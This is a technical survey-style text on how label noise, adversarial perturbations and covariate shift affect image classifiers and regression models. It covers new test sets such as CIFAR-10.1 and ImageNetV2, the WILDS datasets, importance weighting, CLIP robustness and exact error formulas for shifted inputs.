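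Each remaining ball should contain, on average, at least 16,600 × 1/200 × 0.1 ≈ 8.3 mislabelled examples of the class. The chance that a particular ball contains none is at most e^(−8.3), or about 1 in 4,000, so the chance that at least one of up to 100 balls contains none is at most 2.5%. The other 2.5% in δ covers the chance that the training set contains too few examples of the class.

Two points in the same ball of radius ρ/2 are at most ρ apart. Every input of the chosen class in a remaining ball is therefore within distance ρ of a mislabelled training example, where an interpolating classifier must be wrong. The chosen class has at least half of the mass μ(C), and these inputs have at least half of that class's share, which gives the μ(C)/4 in the theorem.

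### Why the theorem does not explain the experiments

The theorem is hard to apply to images because covering them takes so many balls. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1 and the attack can change every pixel by up to ρ = 0.2, a ball of radius 0.1 is a cube with sides of length 0.2. Five of these lengths cover the range of one pixel, so covering all possible images takes 5^784 cubes, or about 10^548. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem would require about 10^553 training examples, while MNIST has 60,000.

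Most possible arrangements of pixels look nothing like digits, so a smaller region C could need far fewer balls. Paleka and Sanyal checked whether this could make the explanation work. If images effectively vary in only k dimensions, the number of balls grows as (1/ρ)^k, and the required sample size grows as 1/(η ρ^k). For a fixed training set, an attack four times as large should then need 4^k times less label noise to have the same effect. In the CIFAR-10 results, it needed seven times less. Solving 4^k = 7 gives k ≈ 1.4, which is too low because photographs of cats, trucks and ships clearly vary in more than one or two dimensions.

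No proof can close the gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case in which inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and an interpolating classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples with an adversarial error that approaches zero as d grows. The classifier follows the correct rule everywhere except at the mislabelled points. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere are so far apart that a new input is almost never close enough to a mislabelled point for an adversarial perturbation to reach it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and with d = 3,072, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion, far more than the 50,000 images in the training set.

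Memorising wrong labels therefore need not make a classifier vulnerable at realistic sample sizes. Paleka and Sanyal attribute the vulnerability of real networks to inductive bias, the tendency of a type of model and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A network may fit a wrong label by creating a much larger error region than necessary.

They illustrate this with data that lie on a horizontal line in a plane. One classifier is wrong only at the mislabelled points, so few inputs are at risk. Another has a T-shaped error region above each mislabelled point. The stem touches the line only at that point, so accuracy on the line barely changes, but the bar runs above a long stretch of the line. An adversary can cause an error by moving any input below the bar slightly upwards. In this example, a number of training examples proportional to 1/η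 is enough to make a large share of inputs vulnerable, so only a few examples need to be mislabelled.

The altered inputs in the T example lie off the line, so they do not resemble any real data. Earlier studies had observed the same of adversarial examples for neural networks. Paleka and Sanyal present some experimental evidence that networks behave similarly, but they describe the T shape as an illustration, not an exact account. They conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the required sample size grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and hidden units. Proving this would bring the theory much closer to the experiments.

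### Human errors and uniform noise

Paleka and Sanyal also found that uniform label noise is almost as harmful in the worst case as poisoning, in which an adversary chooses where to put the mislabelled examples. With a training set larger by roughly a factor of log m and an attack size twice as large, uniform noise is guaranteed to cause at least half as much adversarial error as the best poisoning strategy. An adversary gains most by spreading the wrong labels over the densest parts of the data, and enough random flips will land in those parts anyway.

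In their experiments, human labeling errors led to lower adversarial error than uniform noise at the same rate on both datasets. They trained networks to interpolate the majority-vote labels in CIFAR-10N, about 9% of which are wrong, and human labels for CIFAR-100, about 40% of which are wrong. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

Their explanation is that people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few other images near them. Suppose that half of all images belong to 10 common types and half to 10,000 rare ones, and that an attack can turn any image into another of the same type. In a training set of 1,000 images with 100 wrong labels, uniform noise puts about 50 on common types, or about five on each. Nearly every common image is then open to attack. If all 100 errors fall on rare types instead, they affect at most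 100 of the 10,000 rare types, and those 100 types contain only 0.5% of all images.

As evidence, Paleka and Sanyal used a memorisation score similar to that of Lim and colleagues. Images that people had mislabelled scored higher than average, which suggests that these images were unusual. But comparing human errors with uniform noise does not isolate the effect of unusual images, because human errors also tend to confuse similar classes. A synthetic set with the same confusion rates between classes as the human labels, like the one Wei and colleagues built, would have separated the two explanations.

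This result is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that human errors reduced ordinary accuracy more than synthetic ones did, partly because the two teams used different synthetic noise. Also, a network that learns patterns from clustered human errors makes mistakes on ordinary test images, whereas scattered errors cause isolated mistakes that an adversary can find.

### Adversarial training and wrong labels

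Adversarial training makes wrong labels harder to fit. Each step alters the training images to increase the loss, then trains the network to give the altered images the recorded labels. To fit a mislabelled image, the network must therefore give the wrong label to every image in a neighbourhood around it. If correctly labelled images are so close that their neighbourhoods overlap with this one, no classifier can fit them all, because images in the overlap would need two different labels.

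Sanyal and colleagues randomised some of the labels in MNIST and adversarially trained a network on the result. The network failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels. They also found mislabelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR datasets, and adversarially trained networks failed to fit some of those too.

This resistance can help find wrong labels. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that counts the projected gradient descent steps needed to change a network's prediction. Images that need few steps are more likely to have wrong labels, because the surrounding region mostly belongs to another class.

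Unusual images with correct labels can also be hard to fit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, distinguishes harmful unusual examples from benign ones. Memorising the benign ones improves ordinary accuracy but has little effect on adversarial robustness. Benign Adversarial Training is designed to fit the benign examples and reduce the influence of the harmful ones. The survey also reports that networks can memorise adversarial examples with completely random labels, depending on the training algorithm, so adversarial training discourages memorisation but does not rule it out.

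Adversarial training can also create label noise. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that an altered image keeps the label of the original, although the alteration may have changed which labels are likely. Suppose 90% of chest X-rays like the original show pneumonia, but only 70% of those like the altered version do. Adversarial training still labels the altered version as pneumonia 90% of the time. The paper argues that this mismatch helps explain robust overfitting, in which adversarial error rises on new data late in training while still falling on the training data.

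*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that memorisation can make adversarial training fail even when every label is correct. In its simplified model, some training examples lack a feature that the network can learn, so the network fits them by memorising their nuisance features. Adversarial error falls almost to zero on the training set but stays near or above one half on new data, which is no better than guessing between the two classes.

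Cleaning the labels removes one cause of adversarial error, but Sanyal and colleagues found that it is not enough to make a network robust. They suggested that networks also learn poor representations, or internal descriptions of the input that make small changes matter too much. They supported this with simple mathematical examples in which the choice of representation has a large effect on adversarial error. The pixel-averaging rule for X-rays has a similar weakness, even when every label is correct.

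### Defences against both problems

*DINA* (2025) notes that most research has treated wrong labels and adversarial inputs separately. It proposes a joint defence for language systems such as chatbots, content moderation and fraud detection, where an attacker may both corrupt the training labels and alter the text the finished system receives. It warns that adversarial training on poisoned labels could amplify the harm. The MNIST result above gives some reason to expect the opposite, but the labels in that experiment were random, and an attacker could choose a more damaging pattern.

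Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, try to handle both problems by changing the loss function. Their loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by, roughly, a power of the probability that the network gives the recorded label. Labels with a very low probability, which are often wrong, therefore have less influence on the parameters. Two settings, β and λ, control how strong the reduction is.

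The method works well against uniform label noise. When half the training labels in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, were wrong, the method reached 84% accuracy on clean test images with a suitable setting, compared with 62% for cross-entropy. Generalised cross-entropy, an existing loss designed for noisy labels, reached 83%, so most of the gain did not require the new method.

The evidence on adversarial attacks is much weaker. Jana and Ghosh trained networks on altered MNIST images and tested them on images altered in the same way. When they used projected gradient descent to alter the images, test accuracy was 99.5% for cross-entropy and at most 99.6% for the new loss. On unaltered images, the new loss reached 59% accuracy at one of the settings they recommend for general use, compared with 65% for cross-entropy.

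The experiments also used a separate, smaller network to generate all the altered images. An adversary who attacks the trained network directly can search for the error regions around the labels it has memorised, and images made for another network may miss those regions. The experiments did not combine wrong labels with attacks either. They therefore do not show whether the new loss reduces the adversarial error that fitted label noise causes.

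## Image classifiers tested on newly collected data

A network can lose accuracy on new photographs even when its labels are right and nobody has tampered with the images. It can be hard to establish what about the photographs causes the loss.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2018, researchers had been developing classifiers on CIFAR-10 for almost ten years, always testing them on the same 10,000 images. Developers keep changes that raise the test score, so some of the progress might have been specific to those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected about 2,000 new test images, now called CIFAR-10.1, for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018).

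The team copied CIFAR-10's original collection procedure as closely as it could. CIFAR-10 is a selection from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small web images sorted by search keyword. A class can have an odd mix of keywords (the most common one for aeroplanes is "stealth bomber"), so the team traced each CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and kept the 25 most common keywords in each class. One researcher chose new images for each keyword, following the original instructions, and another removed unclear ones. The team then matched the keyword proportions to those in CIFAR-10 and discarded near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images. It ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

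Every model was less accurate on the new images. The accuracy of VGG and ResNet, two standard network designs, fell from about 93% to about 85%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. With 2,000 images, chance accounts for only about one percentage point.

The best model's lead over a standard ResNet grew from 4 points on the old test set to 8 on the new images. If newer models had scored well because they were overfitted to the old images, their lead should have shrunk.

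The same team then built ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 images for ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). They gathered candidate photographs from Flickr, the main source of the original images. Mechanical Turk workers then marked the images in grids of 48 that showed a given class. The share of workers who mark an image, called its selection frequency, indicates how easily people recognise the class. The team sampled new images to match the selection frequencies of the original images in each class. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

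The team also made two easier versions from the same candidates. When they accepted only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original images. When they took the ten most frequently selected images in each class, it was 2.1 points higher than on the original images. Average accuracy varied by about 14 points across the three versions. The team had checked the labels in all three by hand, so this difference came from how strictly they chose among correctly labelled photographs.

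### How the selection made ImageNetV2 harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to the matching step. About ten workers had judged each image, which gives only a rough estimate of its true selection frequency. The paper compares the problem to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips each fair coin ten times, about one in 1,000 will land heads every time. Those coins have the same record as the coins in the first pile, but they will land heads only half the time in future flips.

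Many of the Flickr candidates were hard to recognise, and some scored well by luck. In a simplified model of the process, n workers judge each image, and α and β describe how true selection frequencies vary among the candidates. The matched set is then a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered candidates. With ten workers and α = β = 2, 29% of the set is in effect unfiltered.

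Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 new workers about each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although the earlier measurements had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead. When they reweighted the new images to match the old ones on these better estimates, the average accuracy drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. They then used a statistical model to account for the remaining error in 40 votes, which reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

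The original votes also support this explanation. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noisy votes were the cause. Most of the ImageNet drop therefore reflects less recognisable photographs. Recht and colleagues had already suspected that their images were slightly harder, but they had not identified noisy votes as the reason. The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10.1, because its makers matched keywords rather than noisy votes.

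ImageNetV2 is close to covariate shift because harder images became more common while the labels stayed correct. It may not be an exact case, since workers judged whether an image fitted a proposed label, and a looser filter can also change which labels an ambiguous image gets.

### Hospital slides and wildlife cameras

Larger changes are common in practice. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets with realistic shifts, such as a move to a new hospital. It leaves out datasets where a real shift did little harm, so it can show how much harm such shifts can do but can't be used to estimate how often they are harmful.

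Camelyon17, one of the ten datasets, consists of patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the network predicts whether the centre of each patch contains tumour tissue. The training patches came from three Dutch hospitals. The test patches came from another hospital, which the team picked because its slides looked the most different. Average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training slides and 70.3% at the test hospital. Accuracy at the test hospital also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

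At least half of the drop in accuracy at the test hospital was due to the model not having been trained on that hospital's slides, rather than to harder patches. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

Camelyon17 is the closer of the two datasets to pure covariate shift. Half the patches in every set contain tumour, which rules out label shift, and the same rule converts the pathologists' outlines into labels throughout. The hospitals differ mainly in staining, the use of dyes to make tissue visible. As with the X-ray scanners, this is covariate shift if identical patches are equally likely to be labelled as tumour at every hospital. The mix of patients and cancer types may also differ. The equal class sizes are artificial, so data from a real hospital would probably add label shift.

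The other dataset, iWildCam, has 203,029 photographs from 323 motion-triggered cameras. The network must name the animal species or recognise that the frame is empty. Koh and colleagues trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others. Their main score was macro F1, which averages F1 scores across species so that rare species count as much as common ones. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 on the familiar cameras to 31.0 on the new ones. Ordinary accuracy, which depends mostly on common species and empty frames, fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%.

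Each camera has its own mix of species as well as its own background, so this is not pure covariate shift. A blurred brown shape is more likely to be an impala where impalas are common, so P(y | x) changes for the same reason as in the pneumonia example. A network can also learn the background as a spurious feature, linking a particular clearing to the species that visits it.

The iWildCam labels are noisy as well. Some ecologists label every frame in a burst with the same species, including frames with no animal. These errors depend on the input, but Koh and colleagues consider them equally common on familiar and new cameras. The errors should therefore lower the scores on both sets of cameras and explain little of the gap between them.

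Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed for distribution shift, and none clearly beat ordinary training on either dataset. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports some success with training networks further on their own predictions for the new, unlabelled images. The extra training helped on Camelyon17, where all the test images come from one new hospital, but not on two other WILDS datasets whose test images mix many sources.

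### The line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

Recht and colleagues had noticed that their models kept almost the same ranking on the new test sets. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern in many other settings. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted their out-of-distribution accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy. For most shifts the points lay close to a straight line, which explained 99.5% of the variation for CIFAR-10.1, 99.6% for ImageNetV2 and 98.4% for satellite images from later years.

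The fit is this close only on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy into a position on the normal curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. One VGG network scored 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1, which is a drop from 1.48 to 1.03, or about 0.44. The best model scored 97.1% on CIFAR-10. The same drop would take it to 92.7% on CIFAR-10.1, and it scored 93.0%. An older method that scored 85.6% on CIFAR-10 would fall to 73.2%, and it scored 73.1%.

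A simple model from the 2019 paper by Recht and colleagues shows how this could happen. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If a classifier gets an image right with probability Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy on the whole set is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, μ rises and every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale. That loss is fewer percentage points for the better classifiers, so their smaller drops need not mean that they cope better with change. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true cause. A similar relationship follows from regression theory, the subject of the next section.

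Miller and colleagues found that longer training, more training data of the same kind and different settings moved models along the line relating ordinary accuracy to out-of-distribution accuracy, but not off it. Because any gain in ordinary accuracy will also raise out-of-distribution accuracy, a method claimed to improve robustness to a shift should lift a model above the line. Recht and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and it lay almost exactly on the line.

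In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger networks lost less accuracy as images changed, but this advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for in-distribution accuracy. After this adjustment, size had a slightly negative relationship with out-of-distribution accuracy in one family of networks.

Camelyon17 is a clear exception to the line. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between 50% (chance) and 95% at the new hospital. On iWildCam, the line explained 88% of the variation for networks pretrained on ImageNet and only 54% for the others. The relationship can reverse when the training labels are noisy (discussed in a later section).

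### Weighting examples to match the conditions of use

Covariate shift has a standard remedy called importance weighting. During training, each example's loss counts in proportion to

w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x),

where P_test describes the inputs in use. Inputs that will be more common in use than in training count for more. In expectation, the weighted average loss on the training data equals the ordinary average loss in use, because multiplying P_train(x) by w(x) gives P_test(x). This requires P(y | x) to stay the same.

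Suppose a test set of 1,000 wildlife photographs includes 100 taken at night, but 90% of the photographs the model classifies in use will be taken at night. Each night photograph gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each daytime photograph gets 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. If the model is wrong on 30% of the night photographs and 5% of the daytime ones, its unweighted error is 7.5%, but its users should expect the weighted error of 27.5%.

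The weighted estimate is less precise because it relies mainly on 100 photographs. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 8,111, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/8,111, or about 123. If the training set had no night photographs, calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero, and for the same reason weighting cannot prepare a network for a stain absent from its training slides.

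Weights change what a simple model learns because it cannot fit every training example. A network that interpolates fits them all. Byrd and Lipton (2018) asked in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* whether the weights still matter for such a network.

A model with two training examples shows the difficulty. It computes ax + b from a single feature x and predicts "animal" when the result is positive. A night photograph of an animal has x = 1 and weight 9, and a daytime photograph of empty ground has x = −1 and weight 1/9. Under exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy when predictions are confident and correct, training minimises

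9e^(−(a + b)) + (1/9)e^(−(a − b)).

For any value of a, the best b is ln 9, or about 2.2, which puts the boundary between the two predictions at x = −2.2/a. Since the model already classifies both examples correctly, increasing a keeps lowering the loss. As a increases, the boundary moves from −0.5 when a is 4.4 to −0.01 when a is 220, approaching zero, where equal weights would have put it from the start.

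Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of the weights also faded in real networks. They trained classifiers on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected early predictions, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship with the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the effect. This fits the two-example model, where the effect disappears only because *a* can grow without limit. Removing images of one class had a lasting effect, unlike reducing their weight.

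These experiments weighted examples by class, so they are most relevant to label shift. The explanation also applies to weights that depend on the input, because it requires only that the network can fit every example. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of how the weights' effect fades. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reached the same general conclusion as the original experiments.

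*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) showed that whether importance weights have a permanent effect depends on the loss. Exponential loss and cross-entropy shrink exponentially as predictions become more confident, while the paper's alternative losses shrink more slowly, as a power of the confidence. If the two-example model keeps the same weights but uses a loss of 1/(a + b) for the animal and 1/(a − b) for the empty ground, the best boundary stays at −0.8 however large a becomes, so the weights' effect doesn't fade.

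Stopping training early also preserves the effect of importance weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes theoretical work in which weights still influence accuracy on new data after a limited number of training steps. When Byrd and Lipton adapted BERT, a pretrained language model, to a new task, the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to lose their influence. Developers usually make only three or four passes when adapting the model.

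### Corrupted images with correct labels

A flexible network may not need its training examples to be weighted if enough of them show the new conditions. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* by damaging some of the CIFAR-10 training images and leaving every label unchanged. They used blur, random variation in brightness, and "salt-and-pepper" noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

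A network trained on clean images reached only about 25% accuracy on test images with salt-and-pepper noise in a fifth of their pixels. When 10% to 20% of the training images had the same noise, accuracy on these noisy images rose to about 91%, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 91% and 92%. Because all the images in the noisy test set had this damage, the training and test data differed even more than in the night-photograph example, yet the network did well without importance weights.

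The trade-off was larger for blur. Including a small share of strongly blurred images in the training set raised accuracy on equally blurred test images from about 20% to above 80%. But as that share grew, accuracy on clean images fell by around 20%.

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues suggest that developers reconsider the usual preference for clean data. Their results support this for inputs but not for labels. A damaged photograph of a ship, correctly labelled "ship", shows the network how ships look under poor conditions, which moves P(x) in training closer to P(x) in use. Labelling a clear photograph of a ship "truck" corrupts P(y | x). The experiment tested each network on the type of damage it had trained on, so it does not show whether training with blur, for example, would help with snow or a new camera.

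### Large pretrained models under natural shifts

Many current image models first train on huge web collections that cover far more conditions than ImageNet does. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images paired with captions and can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of possible classes. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) gives the accuracy of a mid-sized CLIP model and several adapted versions on ImageNet and four related test sets. One version, CoOp, tunes the text that accompanies the class names, and another, RLCF, adjusts the model during testing.

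| Test set | CLIP | CoOp | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.9% | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.8% | 49.7% | 71.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 75.2% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1% | 48.0% | 54.3% |

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes ImageNet-A as a set of unaltered photographs that are difficult for ImageNet-trained networks to classify, ImageNet-R as a set of artistic renditions and ImageNet-Sketch as a set of sketches. ImageNet-A covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its scores are not directly comparable with ImageNet scores.

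CLIP's accuracy was 5.9 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, about half the drop in the 2019 study. For a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their ImageNet models would predict 53.9% on ImageNetV2, about seven points below CLIP's result. CLIP did not train on ImageNet's labelled photographs, so both test sets differ from its training data, and its web images may resemble the new photographs about as much as the old ones. The smaller drop therefore does not mean that CLIP adapts better to unfamiliar images.

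Models that learn from images and text also did well in broader comparisons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared 326 image classifiers, and these models took most of the top 15 places for out-of-distribution accuracy. It also found that convolutional networks with more adversarial robustness tended to do worse on shifted images if they had trained on the standard ImageNet collection, but not if they had trained on a much larger version. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that SigLIP2, a newer image-and-text model, was the most robust in nearly all its tests. A version of CLIP designed for robustness scored only 34.2% on ImageNet-A.

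High scores on the older test sets are becoming harder to interpret. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that these sets are now less challenging for models trained on web-scale data. One likely reason is that the web contains many sketches and paintings, so such images may no longer be unfamiliar to these models. The LAION-C benchmark uses new artificial distortions to make the test harder.

Newer models still fail on some natural images. *OODBench* (2026) tested ten leading models that answer questions about images, on questions where guessing would score 50%. All ten did much worse on its harder set of unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones. Even on the easier set, one model fell from 87.8% to 47.2%, and another, which reasoned step by step before answering, fell from 94.6% to 48.2%. Scores below chance suggest that many of these images mislead the models, so the drops are probably larger than users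 would see on typical new photographs.

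## Regression with many features under covariate shift

Tripuraneni and colleagues derived exact formulas for the error under covariate shift, first for ordinary linear regression and then for a simplified neural network. With these formulas, we can calculate beforehand how much accuracy these simpler models will lose, which nobody could do for the models in the experiments on hospital slides and wildlife cameras.

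### Least squares

Regression predicts a number instead of a class. In linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the input's n features, and the weights are the model's coefficients. Suppose the correct values are weighted sums of the features, and each of the m training labels equals the correct value plus a random error with mean zero and variance s². This resembles uniform label noise, because the errors do not depend on the input. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between the predictions and the training labels. Test error here means the average squared difference between the prediction and the correct value on new inputs.

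The case of one feature shows where the formula comes from. If the feature has variance λ in the training data, the fitted slope has a random error with variance of about s²/(mλ), because more widely spread inputs determine the slope more precisely. For a new input x, the prediction is off by x times the error in the slope. If the feature has variance r in the data the model is used on, the average squared error is therefore about s²/m × r/λ.

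With many features, the training inputs form a cloud that extends further in some directions than in others. Among chest X-rays, for example, overall brightness may vary a lot and fine grain only a little. Now λ is the variance of the training inputs along one axis of the cloud, and r is the variance of the test inputs along that axis. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the training inputs, and Σ their covariance matrix. The errors in the fitted coefficients have covariance s²(XXᵀ)⁻¹. If the inputs are Gaussian and m is greater than n + 1, the average of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ over possible training sets is Σ⁻¹/(m − n − 1). Multiplying by the covariance of the test inputs and adding up the directions gives

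test error = s² × n/(m − n − 1) × average of r/λ.

If n and m grow while n/m stays at φ, which must be below 1, the error tends to

s² × φ/(1 − φ) × average of r/λ.

The factor φ/(1 − φ) is 1 with two examples per feature and 9 with ten examples for every nine features.

Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate the formula using inputs with only two levels of variance. In one version, 20% of directions are strong, with variance 4, and 80% are weak, with variance 0.25. The test variance along each direction is proportional to λ^θ, with an average of 1. There is no shift when θ = 1. When θ = 0, the test inputs vary equally in all directions, and the average of r/λ is 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/0.25 = 3.25. When θ = 2, the test inputs vary almost entirely along the strong directions. The errors below are for φ = 0.5 and s² = 0.1.

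| Shift | Test variance, strong directions | Test variance, weak directions | Average of r/λ | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (θ = 1) | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Equal variance (θ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 3.25 | 0.325 |
| Strong directions emphasised (θ = 2) | 4.92 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.031 |

A shift can therefore reduce the error as well as raise it. Since the average test variance is 1, the average of r/λ is a weighted average of 1/λ, so in this example it always lies between 0.25 and 4.

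Label noise and covariate shift multiply in this formula. If s² doubles to 0.2, the unshifted error becomes 0.2 and the error under equal variance becomes 0.65, so the error added by the shift doubles from 0.225 to 0.45. Cleaner labels therefore reduce the added error, even though they don't change the inputs. More data also reduces it, from 0.225 with two examples per feature to 0.025 with ten.

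Without label noise, covariate shift does not increase the error, because least squares recovers the true coefficients exactly and a model with those coefficients predicts correctly for every input, however rare it was in training. This conclusion depends on two conditions.

One assumption is that a linear model can represent the true relationship. Suppose the correct value is x² and the model fits a straight line to noiseless examples spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is x − 1/6, with an average squared error of about 0.006. On inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, the same line has an average squared error of about 1.3, although the correct value is still x².

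The other condition is that there are enough examples to determine the coefficients, which is never true for overparameterised models. Suppose the correct value is the sum of two features, and the only training example has features 2 and 1, so its label is 3. Many pairs of coefficients fit this example, including the true pair, 1 and 1, but the pair with the smallest sum of squares is 1.2 and 0.6. If the features vary independently around zero with variances 4 and 1, that pair's average squared error is 0.04 × 4 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.32. If the variances swap, the error rises to 0.68, again without any label noise.

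### A network with a fixed first layer

Random feature regression is a simple model of a neural network. Each of its h hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs, using random weights, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The random weights stay fixed, and training fits only the final layer, which combines the hidden units' outputs into a prediction. The fit usually includes a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. The model has h adjustable parameters, so it is overparameterised when h exceeds m, the number of training examples.

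Tripuraneni and colleagues calculated the error of this model as n, m and h grow in fixed proportion. In this limit the network can learn only linear functions of its inputs, and the nonlinear part of the hidden units behaves like extra noise. A constant ω measures the size of that part. For ReLU and inputs with average variance 1, ω is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. In a very wide network, the nonlinear part acts like a ridge penalty, even if the developer sets none. Simulations with 512 input features agreed well with the formulas. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) later obtained exact formulas for the same problem by another method.

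The formula is simplest for a very wide network with the best possible penalty. First find the number x that satisfies

1/x = s² + φ × average of λ/(φ + xλ).

The test error is then φ times the average of r/(φ + xλ). When s² is small, x is close to (1 − φ)/s², and the error reduces to the least-squares formula. The two differ in the weak directions, where the least-squares term r/λ can be arbitrarily large, but φr/(φ + xλ) is never more than r, the error from ignoring the direction.

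Applied to the two-level example, again with φ = 0.5 and s² = 0.1, the formulas give these errors:

| Shift | Least squares | Very wide ReLU network, no penalty | Very wide network, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.066 |
| Equal variance | 0.325 | 0.284 | 0.204 |
| Strong directions emphasised | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.024 |

Without label noise, the least-squares errors would all be zero, but the ReLU network without an added penalty would still have errors of 0.067, 0.233 and 0.015. Most of this network's error under the equal-variance shift therefore comes not from label noise but from the built-in penalty, which keeps the network from fully learning the weak directions.

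### Easier and harder shifts

Both models do worse when test variance moves from strong directions to weak ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues generalized this into an ordering of covariate shifts. They compare two shifts with test variances r₁ and r₂ along the same training directions. The first shift is easier than the second if r₁/r₂ never falls as the training variance λ rises and the first shift's average test variance is no larger than the second's.

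For least squares, they proved that the easier shift never has the higher error. (The proposition as printed compares an error with itself, but the proof gives the direction of the inequality.) The proof uses the fact that when one quantity rises with λ and another falls, the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. Here r₁/r₂ rises and 1/λ falls.

In random feature regression, harder shifts raise the error because the network learns weak directions less completely. On average, its coefficient along a direction falls short of the true one by a fraction φ/(φ + xλ). For the network with the best penalty in the table, x is about 6, so the shortfall is 2% along strong directions and 25% along weak ones. The bias is the part of the error that remains after averaging over all possible training sets and first layers. It equals the squared shortfall multiplied by r and averaged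 over directions, so any shift towards weak directions gives more weight to the larger shortfall.

The rest of the error is variance, which need not follow the same order. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that total error follows it if the average input variance stays the same and the label noise s² is no greater than ω. Above ω, the order can reverse. They show this for a ReLU network with four input features and 16 hidden units per training example. They compare an easy shift (θ = 2) with a hard one (θ = −2), using the same two levels of variance as above. In the limit of infinite width, when s² is 0.25, the formula gives an error of 0.45 for the easy shift and 0.93 for the hard one. When s² is 4, the errors are 1.73 and 1.23. With so few examples, the network barely uses the weak directions, so most of the noise it fits ends up in the strong ones, which the easy shift emphasises.

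The reversal may matter little in practice. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 on both shifts, and by the time the order reverses in this example, the network does no better than that on the easy shift. A well-chosen ridge penalty also prevents the reversal. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide networks and found it numerically for the finite network.

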